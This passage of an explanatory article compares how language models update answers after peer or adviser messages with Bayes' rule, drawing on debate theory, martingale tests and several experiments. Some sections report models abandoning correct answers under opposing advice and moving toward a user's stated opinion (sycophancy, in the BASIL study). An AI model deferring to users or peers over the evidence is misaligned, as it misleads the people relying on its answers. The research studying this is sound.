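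The formula also shows how often an ideal receiver would make harmful flips. Suppose there are many questions like this one, the starting probabilities are accurate, the peer's errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers, and the receiver always picks the most probable answer. The receiver would switch when the peer named B or C but keep A when the peer named D, because D's starting probability is too low to overtake A's. It would abandon 13% of its right answers and correct 67% of its wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 70% to about 81%.

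The same receiver would look much worse in an experiment that showed it only wrong peer answers whenever its first answer was right. If the experimenter chose the wrong option at random, the receiver would abandon 67% of its right answers. It would still be following Bayes' rule, but on the assumption that its peers are usually right, which is false in this experiment.

### Several peers

If peers make their errors independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Errors are independent in this sense if, once we know the right answer, one peer's answer doesn't help predict another's. Independent peers will still often agree, because they are often right.

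If the same receiver instead has peers that are right half the time and spread their errors evenly, each peer's answer has a likelihood ratio of 3. After one peer answers B, A is still more probable, at 0.54 to 0.35. Two independent peers answering B have a combined ratio of 9, which makes B more probable, at 0.61 to 0.32. If the second peer copied the first, its answer was certain once the first had answered, so its ratio is 1 and the receiver should stay at 0.54 to 0.35.

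Most real cases lie between these two. If the second peer copies the first peer half the time and otherwise answers independently, its agreement has a ratio of about 1.3 instead of 3, and A stays ahead at 0.49 to 0.41. In this example, the second peer changes the receiver's answer only if it copies less than about 30% of the time.

A peer can also be a copy of the receiver, answering the same prompt. It will then give B as its answer about 15% of the time whether or not B is right, because that is how often the model produces B. The answer would therefore give no new information to a receiver with exact access to its own probabilities. In practice, the copy's written reasoning can still be informative, because it may include a relevant point that the receiver's reasoning missed.

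When peers differ in ability, their votes should have different weights. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that if models err independently, the most accurate way to combine their answers to a question with *K* options is to weight each model by

log[(*K* − 1)*x* / (1 − *x*)],

where *x* is the model's accuracy. This is the formula for a bare answer with evenly spread errors. On a four-option question, one peer that is right 80% of the time outweighs two that are right 50% of the time, since its ratio of 12 is more than their combined 9. When all the models are equally accurate, the weights are equal and a simple majority vote is the best rule.

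Ai and colleagues shuffle the option labels, which spreads errors evenly over the letters A to D, so they don't have to assume that models choose all wrong answers equally often. This works for a program that receives only the letters. A receiver that can read the options may be able to tell which wrong one models tend to choose, and using the same weights would discard that information.

### Debate as repeated inference

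Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, describe a whole debate in these terms. In their account, a model reads a question and infers a hidden "concept" behind it, then writes a response that fits the concept. For a question about a letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*, the concept is the scene in which a character reads the letter. If a response depends only on the model and the concept, the probability of a new response *z* after reading *n* earlier ones is proportional to

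Σ<sub>θ</sub> *P*(*z* | θ) *P*(question | θ) *P*(θ) × *P*(*z*<sub>1</sub> | θ) × … × *P*(*z*<sub>*n*</sub> | θ),

where θ ranges over the possible concepts. Without the factors for *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>*n*</sub>, the expression would describe how the model answers alone. Each response the model reads adds one factor, which favors the concepts that make that response likely.

This has the form of Bayes' rule, but two features make it a poor guide to how far a receiver should move. First, every response gets its own factor, so five copies of one answer count as five pieces of evidence. With the half-reliable peers above, five answers of B would have a combined ratio of 3⁵ = 243 and raise the probability of B to 0.98. If all five came from one source, it should be only 0.35. Second, the receiver uses its own parameters to calculate how likely each response is, as though it had written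 the response itself, so it can't allow for a peer that is better informed or has different weaknesses.

Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows, the concept they share comes to determine the receiver's next response, regardless of the other responses and the question. They call this a tyranny of the majority, but many independent, competent peers ought to outweigh one receiver's first impression. The result is a failure only when the responses are less independent than the formula assumes, as they are when models trained on similar data share a misconception. For that case, they also prove that average accuracy at the end of a debate falls as more of the agents share the misconception.

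One remedy, *diversity pruning*, keeps only the responses that differ most from one another before the next round. This stops duplicates from being counted many times, but it also discards real evidence if the agreeing peers worked independently. Whether it helps depends on how much of their agreement comes from shared errors.

### When the message contains an argument

A peer's answer is useful because the receiver can't see how the peer reached it. An argument shows some of that reasoning. In the extreme case, the peer supplies a complete proof that answer B is right, and the receiver can check every step. No valid proof of B exists if the competing answer A is right, so the receiver should accept B whether the peer is usually right or usually wrong, and the fact that the peer chose B adds no further evidence.

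Many checks are less conclusive than a proof. Kawada and Kellis give the example of 4 × 28 + 15 = 127. A last-digit check shows that the answer must end in 7. If a calculator reports 138, the receiver can reject the report without redoing the sum, however reliable the calculator has been. A wrong report of 137 would pass, but passing is still evidence that a report is right. If the calculator is right 80% of the time and one in ten of its wrong answers ends in the correct digit, passing the check raises the odds that its report is right from 4:1 to 40:1.

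When the receiver can't check an argument so neatly, it can treat how sound the argument looks as another likelihood ratio. For example, arguments from the earlier peer, with reliability 0.8 and evenly spread errors, might look sound to the receiver 90% of the time when the peer's answer is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. The peer's answer alone, with its ratio of 12, would raise the receiver's probability for B from 0.15 to 0.68. An argument for B that looks sound multiplies that ratio by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, and the probability rises to 0.86 instead. One that looks flawed multiplies it by 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or one seventh, which leaves a ratio of about 1.7 and raises the probability only to 0.23.

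A bad argument can justify a smaller move toward a peer's answer than no argument at all, because a peer with the right answer would probably have given a better argument. If the peer almost never gave bad arguments when it was right, a bad argument could even be a reason to move away from its answer. This doesn't apply to a peer whose arguments are equally poor whether it is right or wrong.

The stance still has some value when the receiver's assessment of the argument is unreliable, or when the peer's answer draws on information it didn't write down. Kawada and Kellis's rational receiver adds the log-odds from its check in full, provided the check is well calibrated and independent of what the receiver had already used. A check that merely repeats the reasoning behind the receiver's first answer is not independent. It will tend to reject any argument for a different answer, and that rejection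 is not new evidence.

### What experiments can test

The formulas lead to predictions that don't require an experimenter to know what is happening inside the model:

- **The receiver's first opinion should count once.** Across answers, a rise of one unit in the log-odds before the message should mean a rise of one unit after it. Kawada and Kellis prove this for a rational receiver, and the slopes they measured on arithmetic were only 0.20 to 0.65. In percentages, an unsure receiver should still move further than a confident one.
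- **Movement should follow reliability.** On a four-option question with evenly spread errors, likelihood ratios are 1, 3, 12 and 57 for peers that are right 25%, 50%, 80% and 95% of the time. If a receiver knows these figures and moves by the same amount for all four, it is responding to the presence of an answer and not to its value as evidence.
- **Unusual mistakes should be more persuasive than common ones.** With reliability held fixed, an answer that the peer often gives in error should move the receiver less than one it rarely gives in error.
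- **Copies should add nothing, and order shouldn't matter.** A receiver that knows two messages have a single source should treat them as one. With independent sources, it should end in the same place whichever message comes first.
- **Better arguments should move it further.** For peers that argue better when they are right, a bare answer should fall between a sound argument and a flawed one.

Most of these predictions concern differences between conditions, so they are easier to test than predictions about the absolute size of one revision. Even without knowing how much reliability a receiver assigns to an unnamed peer, an experimenter can test whether a duplicate message causes a further revision.

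### Why a coherent receiver can't predict its own revision

Bayes' rule also requires a receiver's probability for each answer, before it reads a message, to equal its average probability afterward, taken over all the messages that might arrive. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

The four-option receiver gives A a probability of 0.70. With a peer of reliability 0.8 and evenly spread errors, it should expect the following:

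| Peer's answer | Chance of this answer | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 0.97 |
| B | 18% | 0.26 |
| C | 14% | 0.33 |
| D | 10% | 0.45 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is 0.70. If it were 0.60, the receiver would expect the message to lower its confidence in A on average, so it should already be less confident. It can know that disagreement would lower its confidence, as long as the possible increase from agreement balances this.

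He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for the martingale property by fitting a line that predicts the change in a model's stated belief from its starting belief. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which the researchers call *belief entrenchment*. The test needs no answer key, so it can cover open questions.

However, a nonzero slope doesn't prove that the receiver updated incorrectly. The martingale property holds under the receiver's own probabilities, which may be inaccurate. If a model starts at 90% on claims that are true 60% of the time, good evidence will lower its confidence on average even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Similarly, a receiver that sees only disagreeing peers in a scripted experiment will lose confidence on average, because it had no reason to expect the experimenter to hide all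 the agreement.

Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019) derives a test closer to the idea of excessive revision. The test measures *movement* as the sum of squared changes in a probability π, and *uncertainty* as π(1 − π). For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives. In the example, the receiver's uncertainty about whether B is right starts at 0.128 and falls on average to 0.067. The difference, 0.061, equals the average squared change in the probability it gives to B being right.

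Too much movement for the uncertainty removed can mean that a person overreacts to new evidence or neglects what they knew before. Too little can mean underreaction or strong enough confirmation bias. Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% too much movement among more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events. In debates, the test would identify agents that keep changing their minds without becoming surer. It would need many debates, though, because a receiver that started at 50% and swung back and forth between 50% and 90% would need 17 swings to pass Augenblick and Rabin's cutoff for rejecting Bayesian updating from a single sequence.

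### Does this mean that debate can't help?

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) derives a different kind of martingale and concludes that debate alone does not improve expected correctness. In its model, each agent holds a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability that depends on that answer's share of the counts. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching count for every answer it has seen, including its own.

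Suppose five identical agents each hold six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one. On average, three of the five will answer correctly. Adding the five answers to each agent's counts then gives nine and six, so the right answer's share is still 60%. The share rises to 73% if all five are right and falls to 47% if only one is, but its average over all possible outcomes remains 60%. An agent's expected share stays the same whenever its own probability of being right equals the average among the agents it reads. This is true of identical agents that all see one another, but may not be true when agents form a line or a ring and see only their neighbors.

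Their experiments broadly fit the conclusion. With five agents, a majority vote on the first answers averaged 76.9% across seven benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 73.8% for the best debate format. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%. The comparison depends on how software extracts the answers. On the GSM8K mathematics questions, debate scored 75% and voting 67% under an older extraction method, but debate scored 89% and voting 94% under the researchers' own method.

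Support for the martingale itself is more mixed. Among Qwen agents in debate, average accuracy on professional medicine questions stayed at about 80% for five rounds, but on formal logic it fell from 49% to 40%. The series also seems to begin after the first exchange, so it may miss the largest change. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent scored 81%, while the average in round 1 was 54%. The average could also stay flat even if accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others.

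When A is the right answer, a Bayesian's probability for A should rise on average after hearing from a peer, because the peer is then more likely to name A. In the four-option example it rises from 0.70 to 0.84. This is consistent with the ordinary martingale property, in which the average stays flat because it also covers the receiver's uncertainty about which answer is right. In Choi and colleagues' model, the average stays flat even when A is right, because the agents add the same count for every answer regardless of how likely the peer was to be right. Their counts track how often agents like these give each answer rather than how likely each answer is to be true.

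Another theorem in the same paper shows that if the right answer is the most probable one for each agent, a majority vote among enough independent agents is almost always right. The agents seem not to account for this. An agent that did would adopt the majority's answer and become more accurate. Choi and colleagues tested a version of this by making each agent take the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. Following the majority more raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 75.8%, with most of the gain on arithmetic and GSM8K. The agents still did slightly worse on average than a vote with no debate.

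Later papers avoid this result by changing its assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents report their confidence and give more weight to confident peers. If confidence correlates with correctness, beliefs then drift toward the right answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) replaces the symmetrical exchange with a leader and supporters. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the theorem doesn't apply to creative writing, since there is no fixed list of answers to count. All three are consistent with the original proof, which shows that exchange without a way to favor better answers neither helps nor hurts on average.

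### Rival standards for a warranted revision

Bayes' rule requires probabilities, and an experimenter has to decide whose to use. One option is to use the receiver's own. The experimenter elicits the probability it assigns to the peer giving this answer if A were right, and if B were right, then checks whether its revision matches the one Bayes' rule gives. This tests *coherence* and needs no answer key. However, a receiver can easily pass with unfounded probabilities, since one that rates every unfamiliar peer as 99% reliable can adopt all of their answers and still be coherent.

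Another option is the peer's *true reliability*, measured over many questions. This detects misplaced trust, but it unfairly penalizes a receiver that had no way of knowing the figure. It also gives odd results when peers are scripted to always be wrong, because their true reliability is then zero and the ideal response would be to rule out whatever they say.

Reliability alone doesn't settle whether a peer is worth consulting, either. Kawada and Kellis define a threshold that also depends on how the receiver behaves. If *G* is the receiver's accuracy alone, *P*⁺ its accuracy after seeing a right answer and *P*⁻ its accuracy after seeing a wrong one, then consulting the peer helps when its reliability exceeds

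(*G* − *P*⁻) / (*P*⁺ − *P*⁻),

as long as *P*⁺ is greater than *P*⁻. A receiver with accuracies of 60%, 95% and 30% gains from any peer that is right more than 46% of the time. A stronger one with accuracies of 90%, 98% and 60% needs a peer that is right 79% of the time. A peer that is right 70% of the time would help the first and harm the second.

Under a third standard, the best response is the one that was most often correct in similar past cases, regardless of stated beliefs. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) applied this standard to people in 13 experiments. Each participant received a private clue about which of two states was true, saw what earlier participants had chosen, and made a choice. With enough data, one can count how often going against the clue would have been correct in each situation. By this measure, the average participant followed others too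 little, because they went against their own clue only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

This standard can make sensible choices look mistaken when it relies on estimates that contain chance errors. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, point out that Weizsäcker estimated the quality of the clues from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told the participants. In four experimental treatments, the estimates implied that the first participant should go against their clue, even though there was nobody yet to follow. With the true values and a slightly different set of experiments, people went against their clue half the time when the chance that it was wrong was 61%, rather than 68%. They still followed others too little, but by a smaller margin. Anyone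 who estimates a peer's reliability from a small sample and then judges a receiver by that estimate risks the same error.

Philosophers have debated a related case, in which two people with the same evidence and equal ability reach opposite conclusions. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the *equal weight view*, on which you should give the other person's conclusion as much weight as your own. Otherwise, Elga argues, you could decide that you are the better judge merely by noting your disagreements and assuming that the other person made most of the mistakes. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011) rejects the equal weight view but illustrates it with a simple example. On this view, if one person assigns a claim a probability of 0.5 and the other assigns it 0.1, both should move to 0.3.

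Averaging and Bayes' rule can give different results even when people agree. Suppose two independent judges are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and both answer yes. Averaging leaves their confidence at 70%, but Bayes' rule raises it to 84%, because agreement between independent judges is further evidence. Elga notes that with many peers, the equal weight view would also have to account for how independently they reached their conclusions.

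The main alternative is often called the *right-reasons view*. Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that once you have examined the evidence thoroughly, a peer's disagreement does not by itself undermine your conclusion. How far each person should move then depends on whose original opinion better fits the evidence. This protects a sound thinker from giving way to someone else's mistake, but it is hard to use as advice because people who reason badly often feel just as sure as those who reason well. Kelly later adopted an intermediate position, the *total evidence view*, which counts both the original evidence and the fact of disagreement. Kelly also objects to the equal weight view on the grounds that two people may hold slightly different opinions that are both reasonable, in which case neither has to move. Defenders of the equal weight view can avoid this objection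 only by holding that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence.

The right-reasons view resembles the common practice, in experiments on models, of counting every abandoned right answer as a failure. They differ because a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and such a model would not be justified in standing firm even on Kelly's earlier view.

The following case shows how far these standards can diverge. On a question with two options, a receiver gives A a probability of 90%, while a peer answers B with 90% reported confidence. The receiver reports that it and the peer are each right on 80% of such questions. In fact, the peer is right on 70% of them, and the receiver is right only 65% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Their errors are independent.

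| Standard | Probability of A after the disagreement |
|---|---|
| Right reasons, if the receiver's case for A is sound | 0.90 |
| Bayes' rule with the peer's true reliability | 0.79 |
| Bayes' rule with the reliability the receiver states | 0.69 |
| Equal weight, by averaging | 0.50 |
| How often A was right in similar past cases | 0.44 |

A receiver that ended at 0.75 would have moved too far by the first two standards and not far enough by the other three. It would switch to B if it followed the past record, and it would end up undecided if it used equal weight.

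## Experiments that compare models' updates with Bayes' rule

To compare a real model's updates with Bayes' rule, an experimenter needs the receiver's confidence before the message and a measure of the peer's reliability. The most direct approach is to state the peer's reliability in the prompt.

### Advice with a stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. A second prompt then reported advice from another language model, which the researchers had invented. They varied three things:

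- The prompt either displayed the receiver's first answer or hid it behind "xx".
- The advice agreed with that answer, opposed it, or was blank.
- The adviser's stated accuracy ran from 50% to 100% in steps of ten.

This gives 36 versions of the prompt. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions with each. The researchers took its confidence from the probabilities of the tokens "a" and "b", rescaled to match how often the model was right.

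Their *ideal observer* applies Bayes' rule to the receiver's first confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. If a receiver is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the receiver's confidence should fall to 63%.

Some of the results are consistent with Bayes' rule. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer more often when the opposing adviser had a higher stated accuracy, and less often when it had started out confident. But it reacted far too strongly to opposing advice, changing 85% of its answers when its first answer was hidden.

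On a two-option question, an ideal receiver switches only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, as noted in the prompt, so its advice should change nothing. Yet when such an adviser disagreed with Gemma 3 12B, the model switched more than half the time if its confidence was below 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%.

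The table shows results for the three models whose token probabilities the researchers could read. The first two rows show the change in confidence divided by the ideal change when the first answer was hidden. The other rows show final confidence minus ideal confidence, in percentage points.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing advice, change ÷ ideal change | 2.58 | 3.40 | 2.44 |
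| Supporting advice, change ÷ ideal change | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| No advice, first answer hidden | 0 | −8 | −15 |
| Opposing advice, first answer hidden | −30 | −34 | −31 |
| No advice, first answer shown | +21 | +14 | +14 |
| Opposing advice, first answer shown | +9 | +1 | −25 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to opposing advice but not to supporting advice. The evidence about opposing advice is strong, although some of GPT-4o's excess drop in confidence comes from being asked again. Its confidence fell 15 points below the ideal even when the advice was blank, and the ratios include that fall.

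The difference between opposing and supporting advice is less certain, because a confident receiver has little room to become more confident. Suppose a receiver is 90% sure and the adviser is right 80% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, its confidence should move to 97% if the adviser agrees and 69% if the adviser disagrees. A receiver that doubled the log-odds weight of all advice would end at 99% or 36%. Its ratios would be 1.3 for supporting advice and 2.6 for opposing advice, close to those in the table, even though it overreacts equally to both.

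The ideal observer is also only an approximation here. It treats the adviser's errors as independent of the receiver's, but according to the prompt, both models were trained on the same dataset.

### An answer the model can see it gave

Displaying the receiver's first answer had the opposite effect. Gemma 3 12B never changed a displayed answer after blank or supporting advice, and opposing advice changed only 39% of its answers instead of 85%. For OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model whose token probabilities the researchers couldn't read, the rate fell similarly, from 82% to 36%.

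The answer on display is the receiver's own, so it contains no new evidence. Even so, with blank advice it left Gemma 3 12B's confidence 21 points above the ideal. Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **The model might simply copy what it sees.** They asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was still reading the question.
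- **Text in the prompt might outweigh knowledge from training.** They invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the answer and the evidence for it were both in the text. The model still changed its answer much less often when it could see it (17%, compared with 33%).
- **The model might stick to any answer on display.** When the prompt attributed the displayed answer to another language model, the effect disappeared. The model changed 33% of displayed answers and 31% of hidden ones.

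The last result is the opposite of what Bayes' rule implies, because another model's answer can be evidence, but a reminder of the receiver's own choice adds no information if the receiver has access to its own probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related bias in six open-weight models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

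When a receiver sees both its own answer and opposing advice, the two biases shift its confidence in opposite directions. In Gemma 3 27B they almost cancelled, leaving confidence within one point of the ideal. An experimenter who used only that prompt could have wrongly concluded that the model follows Bayes' rule closely. In GPT-4o the bias toward the opposing advice was stronger, and confidence ended 25 points too low. Debate prompts usually repeat each agent's previous response, so the balance between these biases affects whether agents seem stubborn or too easily persuaded.

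### How much of the first opinion survives

A receiver can also revise its belief too far because it gives too little weight to its own initial opinion. To measure this weight, Kawada and Kellis record the log-probability that a model assigns to each of several possible answers to an arithmetic problem before it sees any evidence. They then tell the model that a calculator or a user gave one of those answers, and record the probabilities again. They repeat this with other answers to the same problem and estimate how much an extra unit of initial log-odds adds to the final log-odds. Comparing answers within one problem keeps its difficulty fixed.

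A rational receiver's slope on its initial log-odds is 1. Nine models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families had slopes of 0.20 to 0.65 on arithmetic. At a slope of 0.4, initial odds of 10 to 1 count as only 2.5 to 1, and odds of 100 to 1 as about 6 to 1. The weight was larger when the evidence came in a user's sentence than when the same number came from a tool. Random error in measuring the initial log-odds may explain some of the shortfall, since it flattens the fitted slope even if the receiver follows Bayes' rule.

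The models were easier to persuade of an answer they already found plausible. A Bayesian would be too, so this alone doesn't show bias. With a slope of 1, a Bayesian's first opinion influences its final one more than the models' first opinions did.

A model that underweights its own opinion can look almost identical to one that overweights advice. The table uses the earlier example of a receiver that is 90% sure and an adviser that is right 80% of the time.

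| Receiver | Confidence after opposing advice | Confidence after supporting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 69% | 97% |
| Doubles the weight of advice | 36% | 99% |
| Gives its first opinion a weight of 0.4 | 38% | 91% |

Opposing advice alone hardly distinguishes a receiver that discounts its first opinion from one that overweights advice. Supporting advice separates them, because a receiver that discounts its first opinion gains almost no confidence from agreement. Kumaran and colleagues' models gained slightly more confidence than the ideal, so they look more like the receiver that overweights advice. The two studies used different models and tasks, and both problems may occur.

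The discount matters more when several messages arrive in turn. In Kawada and Kellis's model, the receiver discounts all its earlier beliefs with each new message, so a weight of 0.4 after one message becomes 0.16 after two. The model predicts that the later of two messages has more influence, and that a second source that agrees with the first adds less than it would on its own. Their experiments confirmed both predictions.

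Only the order effect clearly conflicts with Bayes' rule, which gives the same result in either order when the sources are independent. A Bayesian would also discount a second agreeing message if it suspected the second source had copied the first.

### Why the same advice can help a weak receiver and harm a strong one

Kawada and Kellis found that, across their twelve models, the same evidence went from helpful to harmful as the receiving model's competence rose. The change in accuracy from consulting a peer is a gain proportional to how often the peer is right, minus a loss proportional to how often it is wrong.

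The table splits the effect for the two receivers in the earlier example, with a peer that is right 70% of the time:

| | Weaker receiver | Stronger receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy after a right answer from the peer | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy after a wrong answer from the peer | 30% | 60% |
| Gain from right answers | 0.7 × 35 = 24.5 points | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points |
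| Loss from wrong answers | 0.3 × 30 = 9 points | 0.3 × 30 = 9 points |
| Net effect | +15.5 points | −3.4 points |

Each receiver loses 30 points when its peer gives a wrong answer. The stronger receiver has a net loss because it was already right most of the time and had little room to improve.

A Bayesian with accurate beliefs wouldn't lose accuracy on average, because it could keep its own answer whenever the message was too weak to justify a change. The loss therefore shows that the stronger receiver either overestimates the peer or gives too little weight to its own competence. Some of these models adopted answers they had rejected when asked to check them, so the loss isn't always caused by a failure to recognize wrong answers.

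Kawada and Kellis also show that when a source helps some receivers and harms others, no rule based only on the source, such as "always trust the calculator", can be best for every receiver. A source that repeated the receiver's usual mistakes reduced the receiver's accuracy more than a source that made random mistakes at the same rate. A Bayesian receiver would be vulnerable in the same way unless it knew which mistakes the source tended to make.

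### Numbers, plausibility and track records

When an experiment doesn't state how reliable the peers are, Bayes' rule can be compared only with the differences between conditions.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that the first few participants mattered most. When a model also used the group's word on its own, a single participant raised the word's share of answers by an average of 22 percentage points, nearly half the 49-point rise with ten. For every type of question, going from five participants to ten changed the average by less than three points. With ten participants, the rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

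The models almost never followed the group to a word far in meaning from their favorite, and a Bayesian would behave similarly. If a message makes a word's odds nine times higher, a word that starts at 10% rises to 50%, but one that starts at 0.1% rises only to 0.9%. The models' resistance to implausible words and their movement toward plausible ones are therefore both compatible with treating the group as evidence. We can't tell whether the models moved too far without knowing how reliable the participants are.

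The levelling-off could be consistent with Bayes' rule, even though ten independent participants should provide much more evidence than five. An average can flatten because the group's word is already close to 100% on some questions and stays low on others. A receiver may also reasonably treat ten identical, unexplained answers as not independent. GPT-6 Sol's results are harder to explain, because its average shift fell between five and ten participants on all four types of question that moved the models, and more independent evidence wouldn't reduce the shift.

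Batra and colleagues tested whether receivers respond to information about a peer's reliability. They described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record "on questions like this". They measured how far the receiver's log-odds moved toward the peer's answer.

| Change in log-odds toward the peer's answer | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
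|---|---|---|---|
| Strong track record instead of poor | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| Professor instead of member of the public | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

All three models gave more weight to track record than to status, as a Bayesian would. Success on similar questions is more direct evidence of reliability than a title, so a title should add little once the receiver knows that a peer's record is poor. When the record was poor, describing the peer as a professor made almost no difference to Qwen and made Llama and Gemma slightly less willing to follow the peer.

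It is unclear whether the effects are the right size, because "strong" and "poor" aren't numbers. If a receiver took them to mean 80% and 50% accuracy, its odds should be four times higher with the strong record than with the poor one. The measured factors were 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma, so under that interpretation Qwen and Llama respond too little and Gemma too much. Other interpretations could lead to different conclusions.

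### Checking a model against its own probabilities

Another approach is to ask the receiver how it interprets the evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use this to study sycophancy toward users. Their questions ask how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, or whether people in a given country would accept it. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, they ask the model for five probabilities:

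1. X, before any evidence (the prior)
2. E
3. X, given E (the posterior)
4. E, if X is true (the likelihood)
5. E, if X is false (the alternative likelihood)

Bayes' rule gives the posterior that the model *should* have stated:

*P*\*(X | E) = *P*(E | X)*P*(X) / [*P*(E | X)*P*(X) + *P*(E | not X)(1 − *P*(X))].

This formula calculates the probability of E from the model's other estimates, so it doesn't need the model's own estimate of it. If a model gives X a prior of 0.40 and assigns E a probability of 0.60 if X is true and 0.30 if X is false, its posterior should be 0.57. If its reported posterior is 0.75 instead, the error is 0.18. The researchers summarize these errors with the *root mean square error*, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

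The experiments elicit the posterior under three framings. The neutral framing gives only the evidence. The third-party framing adds that a named person believes X, and the user framing instead adds "I believe X". The third-party framing is the closest to a message from a peer model, though it uses a human name and gives no track record.

When asked a single direct question, two of the six models clearly moved toward the named person's opinion. The opinion raised GPT-4o-mini's log-odds by 0.32, enough to take a probability from 50% to 58%, and Mistral 7B's by 0.26. Claude Haiku 4.5, Phi-4 and two small Llama 3.2 models did not clearly move toward it.

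Changing the name to "I" added between 0.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 1.16 (Llama 3.2 1B). Llama 3.2 1B was thus very sensitive to the user's opinion but barely sensitive to a third party's, so a test of sycophancy toward users can be a poor predictor of how a model treats peers.

Training can shift influence from one source to another. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 600 of its own answers that came closest to Bayes' rule. The extra effect of "I" fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of the third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

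#### When pressure reduces the error

A user's opinion can bring a model closer to its Bayesian posterior if the model would otherwise have moved too little. Suppose the posterior should be 0.70 but the model outputs 0.55. If the user's opinion pushes it to 0.68, its error falls from 0.15 to 0.02, even though its understanding of the evidence has not improved. If the model had already gone too far, to 0.80, a similar upward push would increase its error.

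Atwell and colleagues found that, in all six models, a user's opinion that raised the model's answer reduced the error when the model had moved too little and increased it when the model had moved too far, though the increase was not always significant. Much of this follows from arithmetic, because raising an answer that is already too high always increases the error, while raising one that is too low reduces it unless the new answer overshoots the target by more than the original gap. The result is still a useful warning that a lower error doesn't show that a model has used an opinion sensibly.

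The opinions also made little difference to the total error. Before the model saw any opinion, the error ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion raised or lowered it by at most 0.06. Most of the incoherence therefore came from how the models combined their own numbers, not from social pressure.

A test with peers would also need to treat the peer's opinion as evidence. BASIL's Bayesian posterior accounts only for E, so a model that sensibly gave some weight to a knowledgeable third party's opinion could score a larger error. To fix this, the test would need to ask how likely the person would be to hold this opinion if X were true and if X were false, and include both probabilities in the calculation.

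### Do groups of models follow a simple learning rule?

The same approach can describe a whole network. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues asked copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to identify a film from three candidates. In each of 15 rounds, each agent received a descriptive tag, such as "crime", and updated its probabilities, then revised them again after seeing its neighbors' probabilities. The experiment used two networks, one with 12 agents and one with 23.

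In the theory they test, an agent first applies Bayes' rule to its private tag, then takes a weighted average of its own and its neighbors' log-probabilities. The averaging is not Bayesian, because two agents that agree end up no more confident than before, even if their evidence is independent.

The agents' probabilities stayed close to the theory's predictions, and both networks settled on the right film, *Pulp Fiction*. This gives the theory some support as a description, but it doesn't show how the agents weigh one another's views. Firsova and colleagues assumed that each agent gives all its neighbors equal weight, and they didn't test any rival rule against the results. Their prompts also guided the agents through the theory's two steps. Because most tags pointed to the right film, many other rules would have produced similar curves.

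They estimated the likelihood of each tag by showing it to the same model and asking how probable each film was. The predictions therefore depend on how the model interprets the evidence, rightly or wrongly, so a close fit mainly shows that the model's answers are consistent with one another.

### Do different ways of asking give the same probability?

All these comparisons require the receiver's actual probabilities, but different ways of measuring them can give quite different numbers. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B's token probabilities were far too extreme, so they divided the underlying scores by 3.3, which turns a raw probability of 99% into about 80%. However, they sampled the model's answers at temperature 1, so the answers still followed the raw probabilities. In this example, the model would give its favored answer about 99 times in 100 if asked repeatedly, while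 the ideal observer assumed a confidence of 80%.

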